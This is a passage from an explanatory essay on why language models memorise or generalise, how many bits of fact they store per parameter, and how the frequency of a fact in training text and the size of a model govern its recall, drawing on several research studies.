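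In an invented example with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the effective evidence is the square root of N. Suppose memorising reduces the loss by 0.01 and has a complexity term of 30. After 1 million training steps, η is 1,000 × 0.01 − 30 = −20, and the network generalises. After 9 million steps, η is zero. After 16 million, it is +10, and the network memorises.

Setting η to zero and solving for N gives the time at which memorisation takes over:

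N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks lengthen the table and reduce its saving, and the exponent magnifies both effects. In the invented example, suppose a higher D doubles the complexity term to 60 and halves the saving to 0.005. The takeover then comes after 144 million steps, sixteen times as many as before.

In the urn experiments, the time memorisation took to displace the general rule did grow faster than linearly with D. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, but to look for the switch they trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. With 256 and 512 urns, memorisation took over even later than the formula predicted. If ΔL is small enough, N* can grow without limit, and the general rule would then survive any amount of training.

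These experiments repeat each task many times. In a standard run with balls and urns, the network saw 64 sequences at each of 100,000 steps, or 6.4 million in all, which is about 100,000 from each of 64 urns. Repeats favour stored answers, as in the sunset example, so it is not surprising that the network ends up relying on a table here. It has much less chance to memorise a task that appears only a few times. I therefore expect transience to matter most in heavily repeated parts of the training text, though none of the experiments described here measured this.

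The memorised table of urns that displaces the general rule is also accurate. The network predicts better than before for urns in the table, but it loses the ability to deal with new ones.

### Where the thresholds lie

The idea of a threshold in task diversity comes mainly from a 2023 study of linear regression by Raventós and colleagues. As Wurgaft and colleagues describe it, transformers trained on fewer than a critical number of regression tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on more behaved like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also claimed that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because, in their experiments, even networks trained on many tasks moved very slowly towards memorising.

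A newer experiment suggests that each side may be right over a different range. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, systems that jump between ten states with fixed probabilities. A network generalises by counting what has followed the current state earlier in the sequence, and memorises by identifying which training chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities.

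With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them without ever learning to count transitions. Above 94, they abruptly learned the counting rule and later switched to memorising. The training time before this switch grew steeply with the number of chains, and extrapolating the curve gives an infinite time at about 7,000. Gibson and colleagues think that a network never memorises beyond that point, probably because it lacks the capacity to represent and retrieve so many chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the networks had memorised, puts the limit nearer 5,000. The researchers point out that a network whose loss is still falling might yet memorise with longer training.

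Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, found the same dependence on the number of training tasks, using a model simple enough for them to calculate its whole course of training. The single-layer model learns linear regression from examples that each have their own hidden weights. In one comparison, training on 10 tasks brought the error on those tasks almost to zero, while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell steadily. The gap between the two errors shrinks sharply as the number of training tasks increases.

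The number of tasks is only a rough measure of diversity, since a network has to learn little more to handle a thousand nearly identical urns than to handle one. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many independent directions the tasks span. When tasks spanned more directions, networks spent less time on a plateau before learning to use their context, and they generalised better.

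### Does training minimise description length?

One objection is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, doesn't measure or minimise description length. It follows the slope of the loss from the current parameters, so it may miss a short rule that lies beyond a region where the loss is nearly flat, while a long lookup table is easy to reach.

The threshold at 94 chains supports the objection. Gibson and colleagues found that it results from competition between circuits. The circuit that already predicts better has more influence on the output, so it receives more of the correction at each training step, while the other stagnates. An early lead can therefore decide the outcome even if the other circuit would have been better in the end. When the researchers slowed only the learning of the counting rule, without changing the network's architecture, the threshold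 roughly doubled, even though the rule's length as a program stayed the same. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

Measuring G prequentially partly accounts for this, because a rule that is learned slowly gets a larger G. But G then depends on the training procedure as well as the rule, so we can no longer predict that a network will find the truth just from how simple it is.

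Transient generalisation may not need a preference for simplicity either. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains it as underfitting. On this account, a network is always moving towards the memorising solution, but it builds that solution up from the simplest terms, as one might approximate a complicated curve first with a straight line and then with a parabola. The early approximation captures only coarse features of the training tasks, such as their average and spread. These nearly match those of the distribution the tasks came from, so the network generalises at first and stops doing so as it fits the training tasks more closely.

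The formula fits closely, but Wurgaft and colleagues assume a bias towards simplicity rather than deriving it from how networks learn. They call their method rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under given constraints. A network can behave as if it traded loss against complexity even if no mechanism inside it computes that trade-off. Their estimate of complexity is also indirect, because the length of the shortest program is impossible to compute. Instead, they took the Python code for each predictor, together with any table it needs, compressed it with four file-compression programs and used the smallest result, which gives only a loose upper limit on that length. They left out the software library that the predictors share, and so ignored the possibility that some of its basic operations are much easier for a transformer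 than others. They describe their assumption of a simple relation between program length and difficulty for a transformer as a crucial limitation.

Varma and colleagues' explanation has a similar gap. It relies on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it, although more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar regularising effect. Bai and Huang's model shows one way that generalisation can occur without weight decay. When they removed it, the model still switched from memorising to generalising once there were more training tasks than adjustable parameters. With fewer tasks, the model can fit every example exactly in many ways, but once tasks outnumber parameters an exact fit is no longer possible, and the general solution is the best fit that remains.

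On the other side, Wurgaft and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Elmoznino and colleagues, who argue that training on next-token prediction across many sequences does amount to minimising loss and complexity together. Carroll and colleagues arrived at a similar trade-off from a different mathematical starting point. The experiments seem to support a weaker claim than the compression argument. Networks tend to adopt a general rule when there are many different tasks and to memorise when there are few, but the point at which they switch depends on learning speed and capacity as well as on the number of bits each solution takes to describe. In a real language model the switch is unlikely to be sharp. Varma and colleagues note that grokking is sudden because modular addition has just two kinds of circuit with nothing in between, whereas language modelling involves many circuits with a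 wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

### General rules learned from correct data

The data in all of these tasks are true. Varma and colleagues produced grokking with correct sums, and the balls really come from the urns. Where Wurgaft and colleagues added noise, it was random and favoured no alternative rule. The tasks therefore compare learning the general rule with memorising correct answers, and none of them includes a mistaken rule that the network could learn instead.

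Varma and colleagues came closest to testing data with errors when they trained networks on random answers to sums. The networks' parameters had to grow with each added batch of sums, which fits the idea that random errors take a lot of capacity to store. But the training data included no correct answers to compete with the random ones.

If every answer in the training set were instead one too high, so that 100 + 20 came out as 8, the trigonometric circuit would need only a small extra rotation to produce them. The resources it needs would still not depend on the number of sums. Under the theory, there is no reason to expect such a network to grok later than one trained on correct arithmetic.

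## Which facts does a model of limited size keep?

According to the calculation so far, storing an answer saves bits as soon as the answer appears twice. But a real network has a fixed number of parameters, and once they are full, it can store another fact only by losing something else. It may therefore not learn a fact even when storing it would save many times the bits needed to store it.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

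Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, measured model capacity with biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random and turned these details into a few English sentences. Because the draws are random, every detail is an arbitrary fact and the bits are easy to count. It takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits to record one of 200 cities, 16 bits to record one of 67,200 birth dates, and 47.6 bits to record all of one person's details.

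To find out how many of those bits a network held, the researchers measured its loss only on the words that carry the facts. Someone's birth city takes 7.6 bits to record if the network has learned nothing about it, so a network that has a loss of 1 bit on the city already holds the other 6.6. The researchers added up these stored bits over all the people, included a smaller amount for knowing which names occur, and divided the total by the number of parameters to get the bits stored per parameter.

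They trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 million to half a billion parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different words each time, peak storage was just over 2 bits per parameter regardless of depth or width, and no network stored more than 2.3. When the facts totaled less than about 1.8 bits per parameter, the network learned nearly all of them. With only 100 exposures, peak storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

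Other transformer designs also reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, although some held about a quarter less than GPT-2 after 100. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, while rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. That is enough for all the details of about 294 million invented people, or for more than 900 million birth dates at 15 bits each. If each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the model would hold about half as much. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They estimate that these sources contain about 20.5 billion words, so the claim holds only if each word adds less than 0.7 bits of new fact on average.

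Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) arrived at a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-style networks on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token takes 11 bits to record, so a string takes 704, and no string helps to predict another. They calculated how many bits a network had memorised by taking the number of bits needed to record the whole dataset and subtracting the number needed to encode it using the trained network's predictions.

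The networks memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total memorised levelled off at a maximum that depended on the number of parameters. A network with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. The average across all sizes was 3.5 bits per parameter, and the researchers' overall estimate is about 3.6. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the added bits stored nothing.

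The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits comes at least partly from what each team counted. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, but their networks also had to store the English sentences around them and find the right fact from a person's name. Morris and colleagues used random strings, in which every token counts and each string always continues the same way. They also trained for much longer. Over a million training steps, a network learning 36,000 strings would be trained on each one more than 50,000 times. Varied wording doesn't seem to be the cause, because Allen-Zhu and Li got a slightly lower figure when each person had one fixed biography. Neither team isolated the reason, and Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, takes 2 to 4 bits as the range. For facts a model learns from sentences, 2 bits seems the better guide.

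Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model cannot memorise a modern training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. It could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. A network therefore can't realistically memorise all of its training text, errors included, although it may be able to memorise passages that recur often.

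Morris and colleagues also studied what happens when real text exceeds a network's capacity. They had to separate memorisation from generalisation, because a network can predict a passage well without having seen it. For example, a model that can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ can give the answer without having memorised it. They therefore compared each network with a reference model trained on far more text. If the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the network needs only 110, the network has memorised 40 bits of it.

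The networks memorised more as the set of web passages grew, until the text exceeded their capacity. After that, they memorised less and began to predict unseen text better. The researchers suggest that a network without room to store each passage separately has to share information between them. This fits the claim that limited capacity pushes a network towards general accounts, though the experiment did not examine what the networks learned in place of the passages.

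### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A network can store a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on 100,000 invented biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the networks on the same questions about the other half. The training data included these people's biographies but no questions about them.

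When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the networks could complete the original sentences but mostly failed the questions. Larger networks and longer training did not help. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 9.7% with one biography per person and over 96.6% with five differently worded versions with the sentences shuffled. Some of the 9.7% probably comes from guessing, since many of the employers have their headquarters in New York.

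Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to where the networks stored the information. In networks trained on varied biographies, a simple probe could read a person's details from the internal activity at the person's name. In networks trained on one biography per person, the details were spread over the other words of the text, so a question containing only the name did not retrieve them.

The break-even calculation may explain this. If the same four sentences always come before a person's employer, a network can predict the employer from those sentences, so linking it to the name saves no capacity. When the order and wording vary, only the name reliably comes before the employer. Each new wording then acts as a new context, so storing the employer once, linked to the name, takes less capacity than storing a separate continuation for every version. Varied wording also takes up little capacity.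 When Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model write 40 versions of each biography, the networks still stored about 2 bits of fact per parameter.

A model can learn to use a fact without seeing it rephrased if it sees rephrasings of other facts. Giving varied biographies to only some of the invented people, whom the researchers call celebrities, also considerably raised accuracy for people with just one. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training similarly raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. A rare fact in ordinary text may therefore be usable because the model has already learned from text about well-known people to attach facts to names. However, the model must first store the fact, and the networks in these experiments had little else to learn.

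### Facts that never get in

Text dense with facts makes up a minority of a real model's training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that Wikipedia accounts for less than 0.1% of the tokens used to train OLMo 2, a family of openly documented language models. To find out how much a model learns from such a small share, they mixed invented biographies with a large collection of web pages and trained models with the Pythia architecture, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the mixture.

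Each biography gave five random details, with the sentences shuffled and each detail worded in one of five ways. This gave the training text the variety that makes facts usable. To test a fact, the researchers supplied the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if it matched exactly. The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that came from the biographies.

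A network with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 people in the biographies, gave these results. Guessing would score 0.44%.

| Mixing ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Accuracy barely differed from guessing up to a ratio of 0.25 and rose steadily only above 0.3. When a network with 410 million parameters had four times as many people to learn, its accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached about 80% at 0.4. Networks with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps with smaller sets of people. When the researchers fixed the ratio and varied the network's size, accuracy stayed near zero below a certain size and then quickly rose above 60%. This threshold size was larger at lower ratios.

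The failing networks had apparently learned which answers were possible, which helps with every biography, but not which answer belonged to which person. A 410-million-parameter network with no biographies in its training text scored zero. With a ratio of 0.1, it gave the right university 0.33% of the time and the right subject 1.01% of the time, almost exactly the rates expected from choosing at random among the 300 universities and 100 subjects in the data.

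Training for longer hardly helped. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter run sixteenfold, to 512 billion tokens. Accuracy was still near zero, although each biography appeared about 3,000 times and about 1,000 exposures had been enough to fill Allen-Zhu and Li's networks. As the researchers lowered the ratio from 0.8, the training needed to reach a given accuracy at first grew in proportion to 1/ratio, as it would if only the number of exposures mattered. Below about 0.4 it grew much faster. Even an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted less than half the training time needed to reach 40% accuracy at 0.25.

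The network was also large enough to store the biographies. The five details take about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits for all 320,000 people. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 70 million parameters can hold 140 million bits, so the biographies would have needed about a tenth of its capacity.

### Where one more bit saves the most

Gu and colleagues explain these results by comparing training to a fractional knapsack problem. The most valuable way to fill a knapsack with goods that come in any quantity, such as rice and saffron, is to start with whatever is worth the most per kilogram. A network's capacity in bits corresponds to the knapsack's weight limit, and the reduction in total loss corresponds to the value of the goods. An ideal learner would use each bit of capacity on the part of the text where it lowers the total loss most.

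If a fact contains h bits and a share f of all the network's predictions depend on it, storing it saves h bits on each of those predictions and lowers the average loss per token by f × h. Storing the fact also takes up h bits of capacity, so each bit of capacity reduces the loss by f. The size of the fact cancels out, so a 15-bit birth date and a 7-bit university subject are equally good uses of capacity if they come up equally often.

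If a network has nothing to learn except facts of the same frequency p, every bit of capacity is worth the same until it has learned them all. With H for the total number of bits in the facts and M for the capacity, the lowest possible loss is

L(M) = C + p × max(H − M, 0)

where C is the loss that remains when the network knows everything. The number of facts it knows then grows in proportion to its size, as Allen-Zhu and Li found.

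Web text behaves differently because it contains patterns of every degree of usefulness. A small network picks up common words and grammar, and a larger one goes on to patterns that matter less often. Experiments with many sizes of model have found that the loss on such text approximately follows a power law,

L(M) = C + A × M^(−α)

where A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data (C has a different value here). The saving from one more bit is the steepness of this curve, α × A × M^(−α−1), which shrinks as the network grows.

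In a mixture, the network should store a fact only if f is greater than the saving from spending the same bit on web text. Leaving aside a factor for the share of web text in the mixture, the lowest frequency at which a fact gets in is therefore

f_threshold ∝ M^(−(α+1))

The exponent is α + 1 because the threshold depends on the steepness of the loss curve rather than its height. With α = 0.283, the value Gu and colleagues measured for their web text, doubling the capacity lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.4.

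Suppose, with invented figures, that one more bit of capacity used for web text would reduce a model's loss by two billionths of a bit per token. A bit used for a fact that comes up once in a billion tokens would reduce it by only one billionth, so the model leaves the fact out. Training on more tokens doesn't change this, because it multiplies both reductions by the same amount. Over a trillion tokens, the fact appears 1,000 times, and each bit used for it would reduce the total loss by 1,000 bits, compared with 2,000 for web text. Over ten trillion tokens, the reductions are 10,000 and 20,000.

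In this account, the biographies' share of the text matters more than the number of exposures to them. Gu and colleagues found support for this when they varied the number of tokens in each training step. Larger steps contained more biographies, but how efficiently the network learned depended on the number of biographies per token.

The threshold also explains why the network stored either all the biographies or none. They were equally frequent, so each bit of capacity used to store any of them had the same value. Facts in real text vary widely in frequency, so a network would keep those above some cut-off.

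The cut-off depends on how often people write something, whether or not it is true. In the earlier bridge example, fifteen texts gave the wrong opening year and five gave the right one, and the shortest description stored both. If a network's threshold were ten such texts, it would store only the wrong year. Limited capacity can therefore remove a true minority answer that an unlimited description would have kept.

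### Tests of the threshold law

Gu and colleagues tested the predicted exponent with 10,000 biographies, which together made up 1% of the training text and were divided into 100 groups of very different frequency. For networks of several sizes, they found the first group, going from most to least frequent, where accuracy fell below 80%. That group's frequency fell with network size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152.

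Gu and colleagues obtained the prediction separately, from the loss on web text alone, which gave α = 0.283 and so a predicted exponent of 1.283. With that exponent, a network ten times larger should have a threshold about 19 times lower, whereas the measured exponent gives a factor of about 14. They consider the values close. The match is a good sign for the theory, because the fit to web text does not involve biographies, but the networks were small and most of the paper's experiments ran only once.

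The researchers tested real facts with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from the database Wikidata. Counting how often each fact appears in trillions of tokens is difficult, so they used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page as a stand-in. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it still answered 60% of the questions correctly. Within each of three families of openly released models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2), this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, as the theory predicts, but the exponent differed between families.

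This check is much weaker than the one with biographies. Page views measure what people look up, which may differ from what they write about, and the theory doesn't predict a particular slope for any family. When the researchers fitted one line to 30 models and used it in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to more than 3 trillion parameters.

The theory also predicts a sharper transition than the one in the table. If the 70-million-parameter network holds 140 million bits, the formula implies it should go from storing no biographies to storing all of them as their frequency rises by about 15%. In the experiment, raising the mixing ratio by 50%, from 0.3 to 0.45, increased accuracy only from 7% to 58%. One likely reason is that the theory describes a network trained until it can't improve further, and 32 billion tokens may not have been enough to reach that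 point.

Forgetting could also explain a threshold, because training on other text may erase a rare fact before it appears again. Gu and colleagues mention work by Chang and colleagues, who inserted new facts during training, tracked how fast the network lost them, and conjectured from this that facts below some frequency are never retained. Larger models forget more slowly, so the threshold would be lower for them under this explanation too. Only the capacity explanation predicts roughly how fast the threshold falls with model size, but forgetting and limited capacity could both contribute.

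### Raising a fact's frequency

If frequency determines which facts a model keeps, a developer who can't give a set of facts more of the training text can still make some of those facts more frequent. The simplest way is to remove some facts from the set, so that the rest appear more often in the same amount of text.

Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter network and 1.28 million invented people, at a mixing ratio of 0.2. Accuracy was 0.4% with everyone included, 23.5% with a random quarter of the people, and 39.8% with 56% of them. With 62.5%, it fell to 1.2%. Accuracy appears to be measured over all 1.28 million people, which would mean the network learned nearly all of the quarter it saw. Going from 720,000 people to 800,000 made each person only 10% less frequent, so the transition here was about as abrupt as the theory predicts.

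The method also worked on data about real people. The researchers continued training an existing Pythia model on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies for about 275,000 people, plus ten paraphrases of each. The model learned 4 times as many birth dates when they removed half of the people from the data.

Their other remedy was to restate each person's name, birth date and occupation in a line of a few words. They added these lines to the full paragraphs and kept the total share of biographical text at 10%. Because the lines were short, each fact could appear more often in the same number of tokens. When the added lines came to 10% of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned 4 times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many.

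A modest rise in frequency could have such a large effect because many of the facts were just below the threshold. Training on the compact lines alone might have left the model able to recite the facts but not use them, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies. Here the paraphrases added variety, and the test sentence differed from the added lines. After this extra training, the model's average score on five general tests fell by just under 2 percentage points, only slightly more than with the full paragraphs alone.

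Both remedies rely on someone choosing which facts the model should use its limited capacity to store. With ordinary training text, the choice depends on what people happen to write about.

### General rules compete for the same room

Biographies consist of arbitrary facts, whereas the argument for a truthful world model depends on general rules. Rules might avoid the threshold because they take up little room relative to how much they explain. Gu and colleagues tested this with the formula for the slope of a line through two points.

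The slope of a line is the difference in height between two points divided by the horizontal distance between them, so a line through (10, 20) and (14, 32) has a slope of 12/4 = 3. The researchers removed every document containing the word "slope" from a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced those documents with their own worked examples. Each example used new random coordinates from 0 to 99 and showed the calculation step by step. They mixed this collection with general web text, trained networks from scratch on the mixture and tested them on 1,000 random slope questions.

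The same thresholds appeared. At a fixed ratio, small networks failed almost completely and larger ones succeeded. A 70-million-parameter network learned the procedure only once the mathematical pages made up enough of its text. The successful networks had not simply memorized the answers. A typical run at a ratio of 0.4 included fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible questions, yet the network answered about 60% of random questions correctly.

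The researchers confirmed this with a harder version of the task, in which networks had to find the largest of 30 numbers and there were 10⁶⁰ possible inputs. Accuracy again jumped at a certain network size and a certain ratio, and a 70-million-parameter network reached 60% after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples.

Applying the knapsack account to the earlier sunset example shows when a rule uses capacity better than stored answers. The astronomical model took 10,000 bits and saved 6.5 bits on each question. If sunset questions make up a share f of all predictions, each bit used for the rule saves an average of 6.5 × f / 10,000, or f / 1,538, bits per prediction. If there are n equally common questions, each comes up with frequency f / n. A stored answer takes 6.5 bits and saves 6.5 bits each time its question comes up, so each bit used for stored answers saves an average of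 f / n bits per prediction. The rule therefore saves more per bit when n exceeds 1,538, the same break-even point as before.

The break-even point therefore determines whether a rule or a list is the better use of capacity, while the threshold determines whether the network should store either. Suppose again that each bit of capacity used for web text saves two billionths of a bit per token, and that people ask about 100,000 different sunsets. Stored answers are worth keeping only if sunset times make up at least 1 in 5,000 predictions. The rule needs only about 1 in 325,000, a share 65 times smaller. If sunset times are rarer than that, the network should keep neither, even though the rule would greatly shorten the description of the sunset texts.

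The comparison between rules and facts has limits. Gu and colleagues prove their threshold for independent facts, where half the capacity gives half the benefit, but half of the slope formula may give no benefit at all. The formula also seems too short for a lack of capacity to explain why it wasn't learned, although the parts of a network that compute it may need far more capacity than its written length suggests. The thresholds for rules might depend more on how fast a network learns, which also moved the switching point in the experiments of Gibson and colleagues.

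Whatever the mechanism, a network can fail to learn a correct and compact rule because too little of the text uses it. The threshold, like the break-even point, should be lower for a rule whose parts the network has already learned from other text. If the remaining part takes a tenth of the capacity needed for the whole rule, each bit used to store it reduces prediction loss ten times as much. For a rule that shares no parts with others, better predictions on the few texts that use it have to justify the capacity for the whole rule.

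## How well do real language models recall rare facts?

Researchers who train a network on invented biographies can choose how often each fact appears. When they study a company's model, trained on much of the web, they have to work out afterwards how much training text there was about a fact, then test the model on it.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the relevant training documents for tens of thousands of trivia questions. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

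A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something useful. Counting documents that mention both names is therefore a rough measure, but it works better than counting documents that mention only Dante or only Florence. Those simpler counts did not correlate with accuracy for questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

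Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Questions about obscure things do not appear to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

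To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they chose 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model had already done badly on those. The experiment is good evidence that recall of common facts depends on the relevant documents, but it can't show how much difference a few extra documents make to recall of a rare fact.

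### The estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would need to be to answer the rare questions. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of their size (R² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people or a strong system built for such questions. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, which suggests how imprecise the extrapolation is.

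No known model comes close to either figure, but recall has improved a great deal. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on the SimpleQA Verified test rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes the test as 1,000 short factual questions, about three-fifths of which ask for a date, a person or a number, so most of the answers are arbitrary facts. The test measures memory only if the model has no tools, because models with tools get nearly perfect scores (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025).

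These results suggest that the estimate was far too pessimistic as a forecast, though they don't refute it directly, because nobody has counted the relevant documents for each SimpleQA question. The estimate describes a larger BLOOM with nothing else changed, but developers have since changed the training text and methods too, and they use far more text. When Kandpal and colleagues wrote, the largest models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues use as an example was trained on 15 trillion. A fact with fifty relevant documents in BLOOM's training text may well have many more in a newer model's.

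### A law for size and topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 references. The topics form six groups, each going from broad to narrow. One group starts with education, which has about 5.9 million works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature. It then narrows to girls' education, school dropout, and finally school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32 works.

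References suit this purpose because they are arbitrary facts that are easy to check in catalogues. SourceVerify, an automated service, looked for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other indexes, then compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Each field scored 1 if it matched, somewhat less if it partly matched, 0 if SourceVerify couldn't confirm it, and −1 if it was contradicted. The reference's authenticity was the weighted average of these scores, or zero if that average was negative. Smith and colleagues multiplied authenticity by a relevance score from a language model and called the result quality.

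One of the researchers is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the other four ran the comparison with human raters. SourceVerify agreed with the humans on 94.4% of ratings. All the disagreements were over real papers that it had failed to confirm, usually because the model had got some detail wrong. It never accepted a fabricated reference, so the scores are more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

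To fit a law, the researchers used 16 dense models, which means models that use all their parameters for every token. Each combination of a model and a topic gave one score, 384 in all, and the fitted formula is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, which give sensible scores when P is in billions.

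For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 100,000 works, the sum inside the brackets is 2.73 + 2.30 − 5.19 = −0.16, so the predicted quality is 0.46. For a topic with 10,000 works, the sum falls by 0.46 and the predicted quality drops to 0.35. A larger model can make up for this if log₁₀ P increases by 0.46/α = 0.46/1.48 = 0.31, which means multiplying the number of parameters by 10^0.31, or about 2.05. A model with about 143 billion parameters should therefore do as well on the scarcer topic as the 70-billion-parameter model did on the other. Matching that quality on a topic a thousand times scarcer than the first would require a model about 8.6 times as large as the 70-billion-parameter one.

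That is a surprisingly small increase in model size. The exponent that Gu and colleagues measured with biographies implies that a fact ten times rarer needs a model about 7.4 times as large. The results probably differ because S counts works on a topic, not mentions of any particular work. A new paper on malaria mostly adds another work that a model could cite, and only slightly increases the number of citations to the classic ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S conflates the number of facts in a topic with how often texts repeat each one. The models could also cite any works on the topic. On education, a model can list the ten works it recalls best out of millions, but on rural school dropout it has very few to choose from.

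A better measure of a paper's rarity is how often other papers cite it. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Across ten models from four families, the median fell steadily as model size increased. We would expect this if larger models recall rarer facts in addition to the common ones that smaller models already recall.

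### How well the law fits

The formula explains about 60% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.599). Model size alone explains 42%, and the topic adds another 18%. Smith and colleagues report that R² rises to between 0.74 and 0.94 within individual model families, but those figures aren't comparable with the 0.599 because they come from straight lines fitted to the average scores of three to six models, with size as the only variable. (A line through the six published Llama averages reproduces both the reported slope and the 0.94.) The same kind of fit to all 16 models gives 0.794, so limiting the fit to one family improves it less than a comparison with 0.599 would suggest, and the fit for the three Mistral models is worse than the fit for all 16.

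Much of what the formula misses has to do with training. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 each have an 8-billion-parameter version, but Llama's average quality was 0.32 and Qwen's was 0.05 (with its reasoning mode off). This also shows why a trend measured on BLOOM was a poor guide to other models.

The formula is least reliable far outside the data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with a known size (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Using the paper's rounded coefficients lowers that estimate by a third, to about 33 trillion. Both figures also assume that enough of the 32 works are well known to fill a list of ten.

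There is usually a stage of partial recall between knowing a reference and inventing one, in which a model names a real paper but, for example, gets the year wrong or leaves out a co-author. Of the references from the largest Llama, 72% were correct in every detail, 15% were partly correct and 13% had no identifiable source. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the shares were 30%, 28% and 42%. The smallest models mostly repeated one pattern with small changes. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references for political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used an author called Smith in all 24 topics.

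### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues motivate their formula with superposition. A network represents concepts as directions in a space with many dimensions, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. When the network retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions and 0.5% for 40,000.

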